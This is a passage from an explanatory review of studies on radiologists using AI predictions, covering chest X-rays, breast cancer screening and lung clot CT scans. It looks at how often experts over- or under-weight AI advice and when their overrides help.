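Multiplying 4 by 6 is correct only if the two readings are independent both among patients with the condition and among patients without it. But the radiologist and the AI read the same image, so a harmless shadow that is mistaken for disease in one reading may well be mistaken for disease in the other. Suppose the two readings together are therefore only 7 times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. The right probability is then 44%, and a radiologist who multiplies 4 by 6 gets 73% because she counts the shared evidence twice.

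Given what the radiologist has already seen, the AI's reading should multiply the odds by only 7/4, or 1.75, rather than by 6. This raises the probability from 31% to 44%. In this example, the double-counting radiologist would have been more accurate without the AI, because 73% is 29 points too high and the unassisted answer of 31% is 13 points too low.

### Automation neglect and signal dependence neglect

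To separate the possible mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that the economist David Grether developed for studying how people revise their beliefs. It uses the logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying by a likelihood ratio becomes addition:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log odds before seeing the AI

The weight on the AI's evidence is b, and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence is d. A radiologist who reasons correctly sets both to 1 and adjusts the AI's likelihood ratio for what they have already seen, which makes it 1.75 in the example.

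Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that it is larger. Signal dependence neglect is the mistake of using the AI's stand-alone ratio, 6, instead of 1.75. A radiologist can make this mistake whatever weight they give the AI.

If automation neglect is the radiologist's only mistake, the AI's help cannot be harmful on average. A radiologist who gives the AI half the weight it deserves multiplies the odds by the square root of 1.75, about 1.32, and ends at 37%, between the unassisted answer of 31% and the correct answer of 44%. If the radiologist orders a follow-up whenever the probability is above 35%, seeing the AI's prediction leads to the right decision. If the cut-off is 40%, the radiologist wrongly skips the follow-up, but would have done the same without the AI.

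The same reasoning holds for any numbers. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight moves towards the right probability but stops short of it. If their new probability has crossed a cut-off, the right probability must be on that side too. So whenever the AI changes the decision, the new decision is the one the radiologist would have made by weighting the AI correctly. The argument assumes that the radiologist still gives full weight to their own reading (d = 1).

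Signal dependence neglect can move a radiologist's probability estimate too far. With a cut-off of 50%, the unassisted radiologist in the example would correctly decide against a follow-up, but the double-counting radiologist would order one. Automation bias can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

Treating the two readings as independent can also push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist's reading again has a likelihood ratio of 4, but the AI gives only a mildly suspicious score, with a stand-alone ratio of 2. If this radiologist has spotted a real case, the AI usually gives a much higher score, so a mild score is a reason for doubt, and the true joint ratio might be only 3. The probability should then fall from 31% to 25%, but a radiologist who assumes independence multiplies 4 by 2 and raises it to 47%.

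Giving the AI less weight makes this mistake smaller but cannot reverse its direction. As long as the weight b is above zero, a radiologist who thinks the AI's score points toward disease will raise their estimated probability of disease when they should lower it.

### What the radiologists' answers revealed

To estimate b and d, the researchers needed pairs of readings of the same patient by the same radiologist, one with AI and one without. The four-reading and before-and-after designs supplied 11,420 such pairs. A machine-learning program estimated how likely the panel was to find a condition present, given both the radiologist's unassisted probabilities and the AI's. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how far the AI's prediction should have moved each radiologist, then compared that with how far the radiologist actually moved.

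The version of the equation with signal dependence neglect fitted much better than two versions that allowed for the overlap, with a misfit score of 3 against 29 and 32. In that version, the radiologists gave the AI far less weight (b = 0.26) than their own readings (d = 0.88).

These two errors can partly cancel. In the first invented example, where the AI's ratio is 6, a radiologist using the estimated weights would end at 44%, which happens to be the right answer, because underweighting the AI makes up for counting the shadow twice. In the example with the mildly suspicious score, the same radiologist would end at 37%, when the right answer is 25%. This suggests that persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could make their assessments less accurate, unless they also learn how much its reading overlaps with their own.

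Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the assessments by the effect that signal dependence neglect should have. The last column shows what the change would have been if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Expected effect of seeing the AI | Share of assessments | Observed change in gap from panel | Change with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
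| Could go either way | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Harmful | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The AI helped a lot in a quarter of the assessments, but smaller harms in the rest cancelled that benefit. The assessments were grouped by the radiologists' unassisted answers, so ordinary variation between readings probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. That variation would not explain why radiologists tended to raise their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, in cases where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

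The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for double counting. Many radiologists' stated probabilities did not match how often the panel found the condition. When the researchers corrected the unassisted probabilities for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, leaving hardly any automation neglect. Signal dependence neglect still fitted best, although every version of the equation fitted much worse than before. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

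They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI. Its scores seem to have been too high. In the single-reading design they averaged about 31%, while the panel found the two conditions in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took a score of 30% literally would have thought the patient's risk was above average, when it may have been below average. If so, part of the remedy is to rescale the AI's scores before radiologists see them, much as weather services correct a model's consistent bias.

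### Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI

If radiologists cannot use the AI's predictions well, a hospital could instead divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. For each level of the AI's prediction, Agarwal and colleagues compared letting the AI decide alone, having a radiologist decide without seeing the prediction, and having a radiologist decide after seeing it. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and that the AI is free, so the best choice depends on how harmful it is to miss a condition.

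When the AI's prediction was below 20%, seeing it helped the radiologists, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them less accurate. A radiologist assisted by the AI is therefore the best choice in few cases.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed condition costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate way of dividing cases between the AI and radiologists was better than having radiologists read everything, and it saved $4.90 per patient. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to send many more cases to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

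The calculation treats one condition at a time, so it probably overstates how much automation would save. A radiologist who checks an X-ray for a cloudy patch will also notice a broken rib. If someone has to look at the image for other reasons, letting the AI decide about the cloudy patch saves little time. Radiologists may also behave differently if they know they are sent only the cases where the AI's prediction is uncertain, because they then know roughly what it predicted.

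Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, has since called for a clear division of work between radiologists and AI. He made the case with the physician Eric Topol in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). In an interview with Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave a common reason for keeping people involved, which is that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a human would not. CheXpert probably made such mistakes, since the best combination of human and AI beat the AI alone, but radiologists who correct them may add as many new ones.

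*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides case by case whether to consult a person and how much of the AI's output to show them. It can adjust to a change in the cost of the person's time without retraining. In tests that included radiologists' recorded readings, the software performed as well as or better than the policies it was compared with.

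There is still little independent evidence on how well such systems would work. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes the data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment as the only suitable public dataset. It also tests its method on two larger collections of X-rays, but has to simulate AI-assisted radiologists' answers for them. Much of the research on allocation therefore relies on the same 324 patients.

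### The panel as the standard

If all five specialists on the panel miss something that the AI correctly spots, the experiment counts the AI's answer as an error. The panel was also often unsure, with an average probability statistically indistinguishable from 50% in more than a quarter of cases. Agarwal and colleagues respond that patients would benefit from diagnoses closer to the combined opinion of several specialists, and that US regulators often use similar panels to evaluate medical AI.

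They also repeated the analysis with other standards, including the average answer of the other participants. The table shows the AI's rank among the radiologists and how much the radiologists' average gap from each standard changed. Standard errors are in brackets, and an effect at least about twice its standard error is statistically significant.

| Standard | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Effect of seeing the AI | Effect of seeing the history |
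|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's verdict | 78% | +0.3 (0.4) | −0.9 (0.4) |
| Panel's verdict, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 (0.4) | −0.4 (0.4) |
| Panel's average probability | not given | −0.6 (0.3) | −0.7 (0.3) |
| Other participants, who saw the history | 43% | +0.8 (0.4) | −1.4 (0.4) |
| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +1.9 (0.4) | +0.3 (0.4) |

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on using the panel of Mount Sinai specialists as the standard. If the other participants set the standard, the AI ranks slightly below the middle. The specialists had more relevant experience, so their verdict is probably the better guide, but the 78% figure is less certain than it seems. The finding that the AI's predictions helped the radiologists little depends less on the choice of standard. Even by the most favourable one, the panel's average probability, the radiologists improved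 by only 0.6 points.

The benefit of the patient's history is also less certain than the main result suggests. It appears only when the people who set the standard had read the history too, not when they had seen only the X-ray. That could be because the history contains real evidence about the patient, or because two people who read the same notes tend to reach the same conclusion. When the researchers corrected for radiologists' tendency to state probabilities too high or too low, the benefit shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer significant.

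On the other hand, none of the patients had an earlier X-ray for comparison. A radiologist in a hospital may know that a shadow has been there unchanged for five years. That knowledge is closer to Meehl's broken leg than a note that says "chest pain" is. The experiment may therefore understate how much contextual information helps in practice.

### An older model and new users

CheXpert dates from 2019. Newer systems may be more accurate and may give fewer of the uncertain predictions that made radiologists less accurate. A better AI could therefore help radiologists more than CheXpert did. But it would also be more accurate on its own, so radiologists using it might still do worse than the AI alone.

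The participants saw the AI's predictions only as a list of probabilities. If the screen had marked the part of the image that raised the AI's score, a radiologist might have realised that the AI was reacting to a shadow they had already taken into account. The experiment did not test whether such marking would have reduced double counting.

Participants were new to this tool, but about 60% had worked with radiology AI before. Before starting, everyone saw figures on CheXpert's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a short test. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation. Giving some participants the chance to win a $120 bonus for accurate answers made no significant difference, and participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who first read these X-rays at Stanford.

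Longer experience with the AI might still help radiologists use it better. In the four-reading design, the effect of the AI did not improve noticeably over the four sessions. But there is no sign that participants found out which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was misleading them. Radiologists in a hospital sometimes do hear how a patient's illness turned out. Agarwal and colleagues say that measuring the effect of training or experience would require a different or longer study.

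### A reanalysis that found a small gain

In June 2026 the economist Daniel Martin published *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, a reanalysis of the same experiment with a more favourable result. Martin found that seeing the AI's predictions raised radiologists' accuracy by 1.79 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.67. The reanalysis selected and scored the data differently, to match an earlier study in which people guessed whether someone in a photograph was over 21.

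Martin's analysis covers only the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. It uses half the patients to measure each radiologist's unassisted skill and the other half to measure the effect of the AI. It weights all radiologists equally, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' average gives more weight to those who read more patients.

The scoring is probably the most important difference. Martin counts an answer as correct if it is on the same side of 50% as the panel's verdict, however far it is from the verdict. Suppose a radiologist raises the probability for one healthy patient from 10% to 30% and lowers it for another from 55% to 45% after seeing the AI's prediction. The radiologist has become less accurate by Agarwal and colleagues' measure, because the average gap from the verdict has grown from 32.5 to 37.5 points, but has gone from one correct answer to two by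 Martin's.

Both measures have flaws. The average gap penalises a change from 10% to 30% even if the patient's treatment stays the same. But a cut-off of 50% does not match the radiologists' decisions very well. Their recommendations suggest that the typical participant considered an unnecessary follow-up half as bad as a missed condition, which implies recommending follow-up from a probability of about 33%. Raising a healthy patient's estimated probability from 20% to 40% would then lead to an unnecessary follow-up, but Martin's score would not change.

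Martin also found that better-calibrated radiologists gained more from the AI, perhaps because they could tell when their own judgment was weak. A radiologist is well calibrated here if their average confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 90% confident on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident. Less accurate radiologists also seemed to gain more, but that result was not statistically significant.

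| Radiologist's unassisted accuracy | Calibration | Estimated change in accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | +5.1 points |
| Low | Poor | +1.4 points |
| High | Good | +2.2 points |
| High | Poor | −1.5 points |

In a revised analysis of all 227 radiologists, Martin found the same two tendencies, and both were significant. However, calibration predicted the gain only when comparing radiologists of similar accuracy. A hospital deciding which radiologists should see the AI's predictions would therefore need to measure both accuracy and calibration, and the expected differences are small. A radiologist one standard deviation better calibrated than an equally accurate colleague gained about half a percentage point more.

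## Breast cancer screening

Breast screening has a firmer reference standard than the chest X-ray experiment, which had to treat a panel's opinion as the right answer. A biopsy can show whether a highly suspicious finding is cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed. Screening programmes also record each reader's assessment, so researchers can count how often radiologists overrode an AI system and, in some studies, how often they were right to do so.

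### Double reading, arbitration and interval cancers

Outside the United States, screening programmes generally use double reading, in which two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breasts). If either reader sees something suspicious, there is usually a further review to decide whether to recall her for tests such as an ultrasound scan and perhaps a biopsy. This review is called arbitration in Britain and a consensus meeting in Germany and Scandinavia. Some centres review only the cases on which the readers disagree, while others review every case that either reader flags for recall.

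A woman whose screening result is clear may still have cancer. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear result but before the next screening is due, often because the woman has noticed symptoms. A next-round cancer is one that they find at the next screening. Some of these cancers were too small to see at the earlier screening or had not yet developed. When experts who know the diagnosis look back at the earlier mammograms, they can see about 20% to 25% of interval cancers.

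That estimate comes from Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, who also measured how many cancers consensus meetings miss when no AI is involved. Among 487,118 Norwegian women, the meetings recalled 19,780, of whom 3,024 had cancer, and dismissed 30,242. Of the dismissed women, 117 developed an interval cancer and 277 had a cancer found at the next screening round. The dismissed women's odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom both readers had passed as clear, so the original suspicions contained some information that the meetings discarded.

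A recall doesn't guarantee a diagnosis either. Another 59 interval cancers occurred in women whom the programme had recalled, tested and cleared.

### Overrides in both directions in Germany

The largest count of overrides comes from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes an AI system, made by the Berlin company Vara, that classifies an examination only when its confidence is high. It tags the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone reads them. For the most suspicious ones, it has a "safety net". If the radiologist reads the images without help and judges them clear, the software then shows a warning and marks the suspicious area. She can change her assessment or reject the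 warning.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used it.

| | Tagged normal, but sent to consensus | Warning shown and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 8,032 of 154,891 | 1,077 of 2,233 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 1.0 | 37.7 |
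| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 2.7 |

For comparison, the AI group as a whole had 14.5 cancers detected per 100 recalls. The women whom radiologists recalled despite a normal tag made up 16% of the group's recalls but 1.2% of its cancers. Only 82 of these 1,905 women had a biopsy.

Not all of the 8,032 referrals were overrides. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one reader used the AI software, and the other may have made the referral without seeing the tag. The software also ran on images from the control group, where neither reader used it, which allows a rough comparison. Radiologists sent 5.1% of the examinations tagged normal to consensus in the control group and 5.2% in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false recalls by exploiting automation bias, but these raw figures show no such effect, though the groups were not strictly comparable.

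Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual AI group. The recall rate would have been 15% lower, rather than 2.5% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer images to read. Norwegian records also suggest that AI can set aside a large share of mammograms while missing few of the cancers that screening detects. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, a study of more than a million examinations, the 70% with the lowest AI scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found. Neither the 16.7% nor the 1.8% accounts for cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed.

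Far more of the accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. This is probably an overstatement, because the software gave its warning as soon as one reader judged the images normal, and the other reader may have flagged some of the same women.

Radiologists declined the other 1,156 warnings, slightly more than half of those they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer. If one in 20 did, the radiologists dismissed 58 cancers, almost three times as many as the programme found among the examinations tagged normal. If almost none did, the radiologists spared more than a thousand women a needless recall. The declined warnings can't be assumed to have the same high yield as the accepted ones, because radiologists presumably accepted the most convincing. It is also unknown how many cancers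 there were among the 536 women whose warnings a radiologist accepted but who were not among the 541 recalled. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for interval and next-round cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

Radiologists detected an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with a similar recall rate. The study was not randomised, and the radiologists' habits seriously biased the comparison. Some used the AI software to get quickly through the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of examination that radiologists were about equally likely to read with either software. The correction held up in several checks, but the estimate depends on it. Some of the study's authors worked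 for Vara.

### Arbitrators and an AI second reader in London

To tell whether experts were right to override the AI, researchers need to know what happened to the women whom the AI flagged and the experts dismissed. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms, so these outcomes were already known. The study started with 50,000 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, of whom 723 had cancer.

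The study compared two ways of screening the same women. One used the opinions two human readers had given at the time. The other kept the first reader's opinion but replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. Together the two methods produced 8,732 cases for arbitration. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, decided these cases again. They saw the mammograms, any images from the previous screening round and the first reader's opinion, along with either the second reader's opinion or the AI's marks.

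The table converts the published percentages into numbers of women. "Before" is the number either reader wanted to recall, and "after" is the number who would have been recalled after arbitration.

| Women | Two human readers, before → after | Human and AI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
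| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| No cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 → 1,570 | about 5,300 → 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged 124 of the interval and next-round cancers, while two human readers flagged 51. Arbitration removed most of that advantage, reducing the totals to 31 and 21. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Sensitivity was low because the count includes cancers that were diagnosed up to three years later. Warren and colleagues concluded that the AI had performed no worse than a human second reader but had not led to earlier detection.

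The AI recommended recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it on 2,307 of them. They also overruled its recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The arbitrators were therefore right in 96% of these 2,400 overrides, and on a simple count of correct answers they greatly improved on the AI's decisions.

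That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most recall flags are false alarms. In a larger companion study of the same system, the AI flagged about 65 women per 1,000, and about 9 of them had cancer. At that rate, a panel that dismissed the AI's flags at random would have been right about 86% of the time.

A better test of the arbitrators' skill is whether they dismissed false alarms more often than cancers. They clearly did for cancers that the original readers had found, rejecting 74% of the AI's false alarms but only 13 of these cancers. They did no better than chance on later cancers. The AI had flagged about 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, or roughly 105 women, and the arbitrators overruled it on 80 of them (76%), about the same rate as for women without cancer.

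### Why the arbitrators rejected correct flags

Part of the explanation is that the AI often correctly flagged a woman as having cancer but marked the wrong area. Warren and colleagues could check the location in 84 of the 93 cases. The AI had not marked the cancer in 36 of them, had marked only the cancer in 24, and had marked the cancer along with other, irrelevant areas in 20. In the remaining four cases, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one correctly. An arbitrator who examines a marked area, finds it harmless and dismisses the case has made a reasonable judgment about that area, even if there is a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

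Earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, probably also played a part. Comparing them with the new images usually helps, because a spot that has not changed in three years is less likely to be cancer. But 75% of the 93 cancers had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the AI. Readers said the earlier images had affected their decision in about two-thirds of the cancers that had them. In some of these cases, an unchanged appearance may have falsely reassured them.

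Mistrust is a third possibility. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study, and none received feedback on the study's cases, which might have helped them learn when to trust the AI.

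*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), a summary of the research for Google, calls for work to build trust among experts and make the AI's results easier to explain. It gives the number of cancers that the arbitrators dismissed but not the number of false alarms. More trust alone might not help much. If arbitrators cannot tell the AI's correct early flags from its false alarms, accepting more flags would find more cancers only by recalling many more healthy women. More precise marks, or a system that also compared earlier images, would help them decide which flags to accept.

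The setting may also have affected the results, because the arbitrators' decisions had no consequences for the women and the sessions took place outside working hours. The comparison also favors human readers on cancers found at the original screening, because two human readers had, by definition, flagged all 352.

### The AI alone and the AI as second reader

The companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), compared the same Google system with the decisions readers had made for 115,973 women at five British screening services. On its own, the AI detected 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, slightly below the first reader's 95.2%. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but marked the exact spot in only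 58% of those.

Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise the number of cancers flagged from about 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, but they did not account for arbitration. In the London study, a similar gain, from 8.8 to 10.4 per 1,000, shrank to 7.6 versus 7.8 after arbitration. A simulation that assumes experts will act on every correct AI flag can therefore greatly overstate the benefit.

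How the AI compared with human readers also depended on whether the readers had earlier mammograms. Among women attending for the first time, who have none, the AI flagged 7.1% for recall and the first reader 11.8%, yet the AI detected slightly more cancers. Among women who had attended before, the AI had the highest recall rate. Arbitrators therefore have better grounds for overruling the AI when they can compare images from two screening rounds.

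Some of the AI's false alarms were predictable from the type of machine. It flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer type but 6.3% of those screened on an older type from the same manufacturer. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system on new patients in 2023, without letting it affect their care, it flagged 11% to 12% of women, at least twice the first readers' rate. They had chosen the cut-off using images from about 2016. Raising the cut-off lowered the rate to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. Anyone who knew about the change of machine could have expected too many alarms and corrected for them without looking at the mammograms.

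Replacing the second reader with AI also shifts work from reading to arbitration. In the London study, ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the one that reviewed all proposed recalls. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

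### Extra reviews in Aberdeen and Sweden

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a different AI system, Mia, on the mammograms of 10,889 women during live screening in Aberdeen. Two people read each woman's mammograms as usual, without seeing the AI's output. If they did not recall a woman but the AI would have, radiologists reviewed her images again with the AI's marks displayed.

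The reviewers recalled 55 of these 1,345 women and dismissed the other 1,290. Eleven of the 55 had cancer. The panel had already dismissed four of those 11 in ordinary arbitration, so the AI's flag corrected a human mistake in those four cases.

In 54% of dismissals, the reviewers' reason was that the area had not changed noticeably since the last mammogram. In 30% it looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. They made most of these decisions within 30 seconds, which need not mean they were careless, since an ordinary reading takes about a minute and calcium in a blood vessel is easy to recognise. Accepting every flag would have nearly quadrupled the number of women recalled. But the three-year follow-up is not yet available, so the number of cancers among the 1,290 is unknown, as it is for the warnings that German radiologists declined.

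The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD suggests that radiologists in consensus meetings give less weight to a flag from AI than to one from a colleague. Two radiologists and AI read the mammograms of each of the 54,991 participants. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the outcomes according to which readers had flagged the woman.

| Flagged by | Share recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer |
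|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Women flagged only by two radiologists were 12 times as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by the AI, but among the women recalled, those flagged by the radiologists were far less likely to have cancer. This looks like automation neglect, the underweighting of AI advice that the chest X-ray experiment tried to measure. The pattern doesn't prove neglect, because those at the meetings may have recalled the few AI-flagged women with obvious signs of cancer and correctly dismissed the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the AI may have flagged women based on signs harder for a radiologist to see, and they plan to check for interval cancers among the women dismissed.

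When two radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, only one recall in 40 found a cancer. In Germany, too, recalling women whose mammograms the AI had not flagged produced many false alarms for each cancer found.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that AI can improve a screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, the system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammograms, and the system also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from an earlier report, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

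| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a press release from Lund University, which ran the trial, reports fewer missed cancers, based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI support made the rate appreciably worse, and it established that it did not.

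The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from detecting more cancers at screening. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some were probably cancers that the next screening round would have found later, when they were larger. Others may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into surrounding tissue, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not, so harmless in-situ cancers are less likely to explain the gain.

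MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, and the published results do not show how often radiologists rejected the AI's marks or what happened to the women in those cases. The radiologists may have improved on the AI's judgments or made them worse, and either could have happened even though the result was better than ordinary double reading. Some of the benefit may also have come from the system assigning a second reader to the women most likely to need one.

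ScreenTrustCAD tested the AI alone. The AI found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests the AI could match the radiologists on detection, but it doesn't show which of the AI's flags they should have overruled.

### How many false recalls a cancer is worth

The overrides in Germany and London raised one kind of error and lowered the other, so whether they helped depends on how bad each error is. A false recall means anxiety, another visit and sometimes a biopsy. A missed cancer may mean a later diagnosis and harsher treatment, and in some cases death. The counts from the two studies show how many errors of one kind the overrides added for each error of the other kind they prevented.

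| Experts' decision | False recalls per cancer |
|---|---|
| Germany: recalled women despite the normal tag | 94 added for each cancer found |
| Germany: accepted a warning and recalled the woman | 1.7 added for each cancer found |
| London: overruled the AI's recall | 25 avoided for each cancer lost |

If missing a cancer is as bad as ten false recalls, the London arbitrators did more good than harm, because they avoided 25 false recalls for each cancer they missed, but the German radiologists' recalls against the normal tag did more harm than good. If missing a cancer is as bad as 200 false recalls, the opposite is true. At 50, both sets of decisions were harmful, and no value makes both beneficial. The German radiologists' decision to accept warnings looks good at almost any reasonable value.

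These rates assume that a recall would have found every cancer lost in London. This is doubtful for the 36 women in whom the AI marked the wrong place, although the tests after a recall might have found some of their cancers. If we count only the 48 women in whom the AI is known to have marked at least one cancer correctly, the arbitrators avoided 48 false recalls for each cancer lost. That makes their decisions easier to defend, but it is still well below the German figure of 94, which is itself uncertain because it rests on only 20 cancers.

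Cancers also differ in how much an early diagnosis matters. The Norwegian figures show how serious a wrong dismissal can be. Interval cancers in women whom consensus meetings had dismissed had a median diameter of 20 millimetres, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 13 millimetres and 22% for invasive cancers found at screening. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, so the two groups are not directly comparable, but delay is unlikely to have helped.

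Some cancers, at the other extreme, grow so slowly that the woman might never have noticed them. In the German study, radiologists detected 1.4 in-situ cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group, while the rise in invasive cancers detected was small enough to be chance. Of the 204 cancers found after a radiologist accepted a warning, 61 were in situ. A radiologist who declines a warning about such a cancer may spare the woman an unnecessary operation, but the decision would count as a miss under most scoring systems.

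A screening programme can reduce false alarms by raising the AI's cut-off instead of having humans override it. Kelly and colleagues found that, with a stricter cut-off, the AI could match the human readers' specificity and still detect a competitive number of cancers. The fairest test of the London arbitrators would therefore set the cut-off so that the AI recalled as many healthy women as they did, then compare the number of cancers each found. If the arbitrators found more, their judgment would be adding accuracy that changing the cut-off could not.

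## Lung scans and heart ultrasound in routine hospital care

Breast screening programmes can check many of their decisions against cancers that doctors diagnose later, but most hospital departments have no such check. Their records show when a doctor disagreed with an AI system, but seldom which was right. Two large studies have counted such disagreements, one on blood clots in the lung and one on heart ultrasound.

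### AI for lung clots at eight hospital sites

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients but fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment. Doctors who suspect one order a CT scan with a dye that makes the blood vessels look white, so a clot appears as a dark gap. A radiologist then searches hundreds of images for these gaps.

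Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 of these scans, which 389 radiologists read at eight sites of an American health system. The sites introduced an AI system between August 2019 and July 2022. It gives a yes or no for each scan. A yes moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and brings up an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area.

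In 99.7% of cases, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived. In some of the disagreements, the radiologist may therefore have formed an opinion independently rather than overriding the AI.

The AI's answer is available for 53,880 scans. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
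|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 4,810 | 940 |
| AI found no clot | 850 | 47,290 |

Radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's positive findings but fewer than 2% of its negative ones. The rarity of clots is enough to explain this difference, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative findings more readily. Any two readers who usually agree, and who find a condition in about a tenth of cases, will show the same pattern. The AI likewise disagreed with 15% of the radiologists' positive diagnoses and 2% of their negative ones.

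### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags over time

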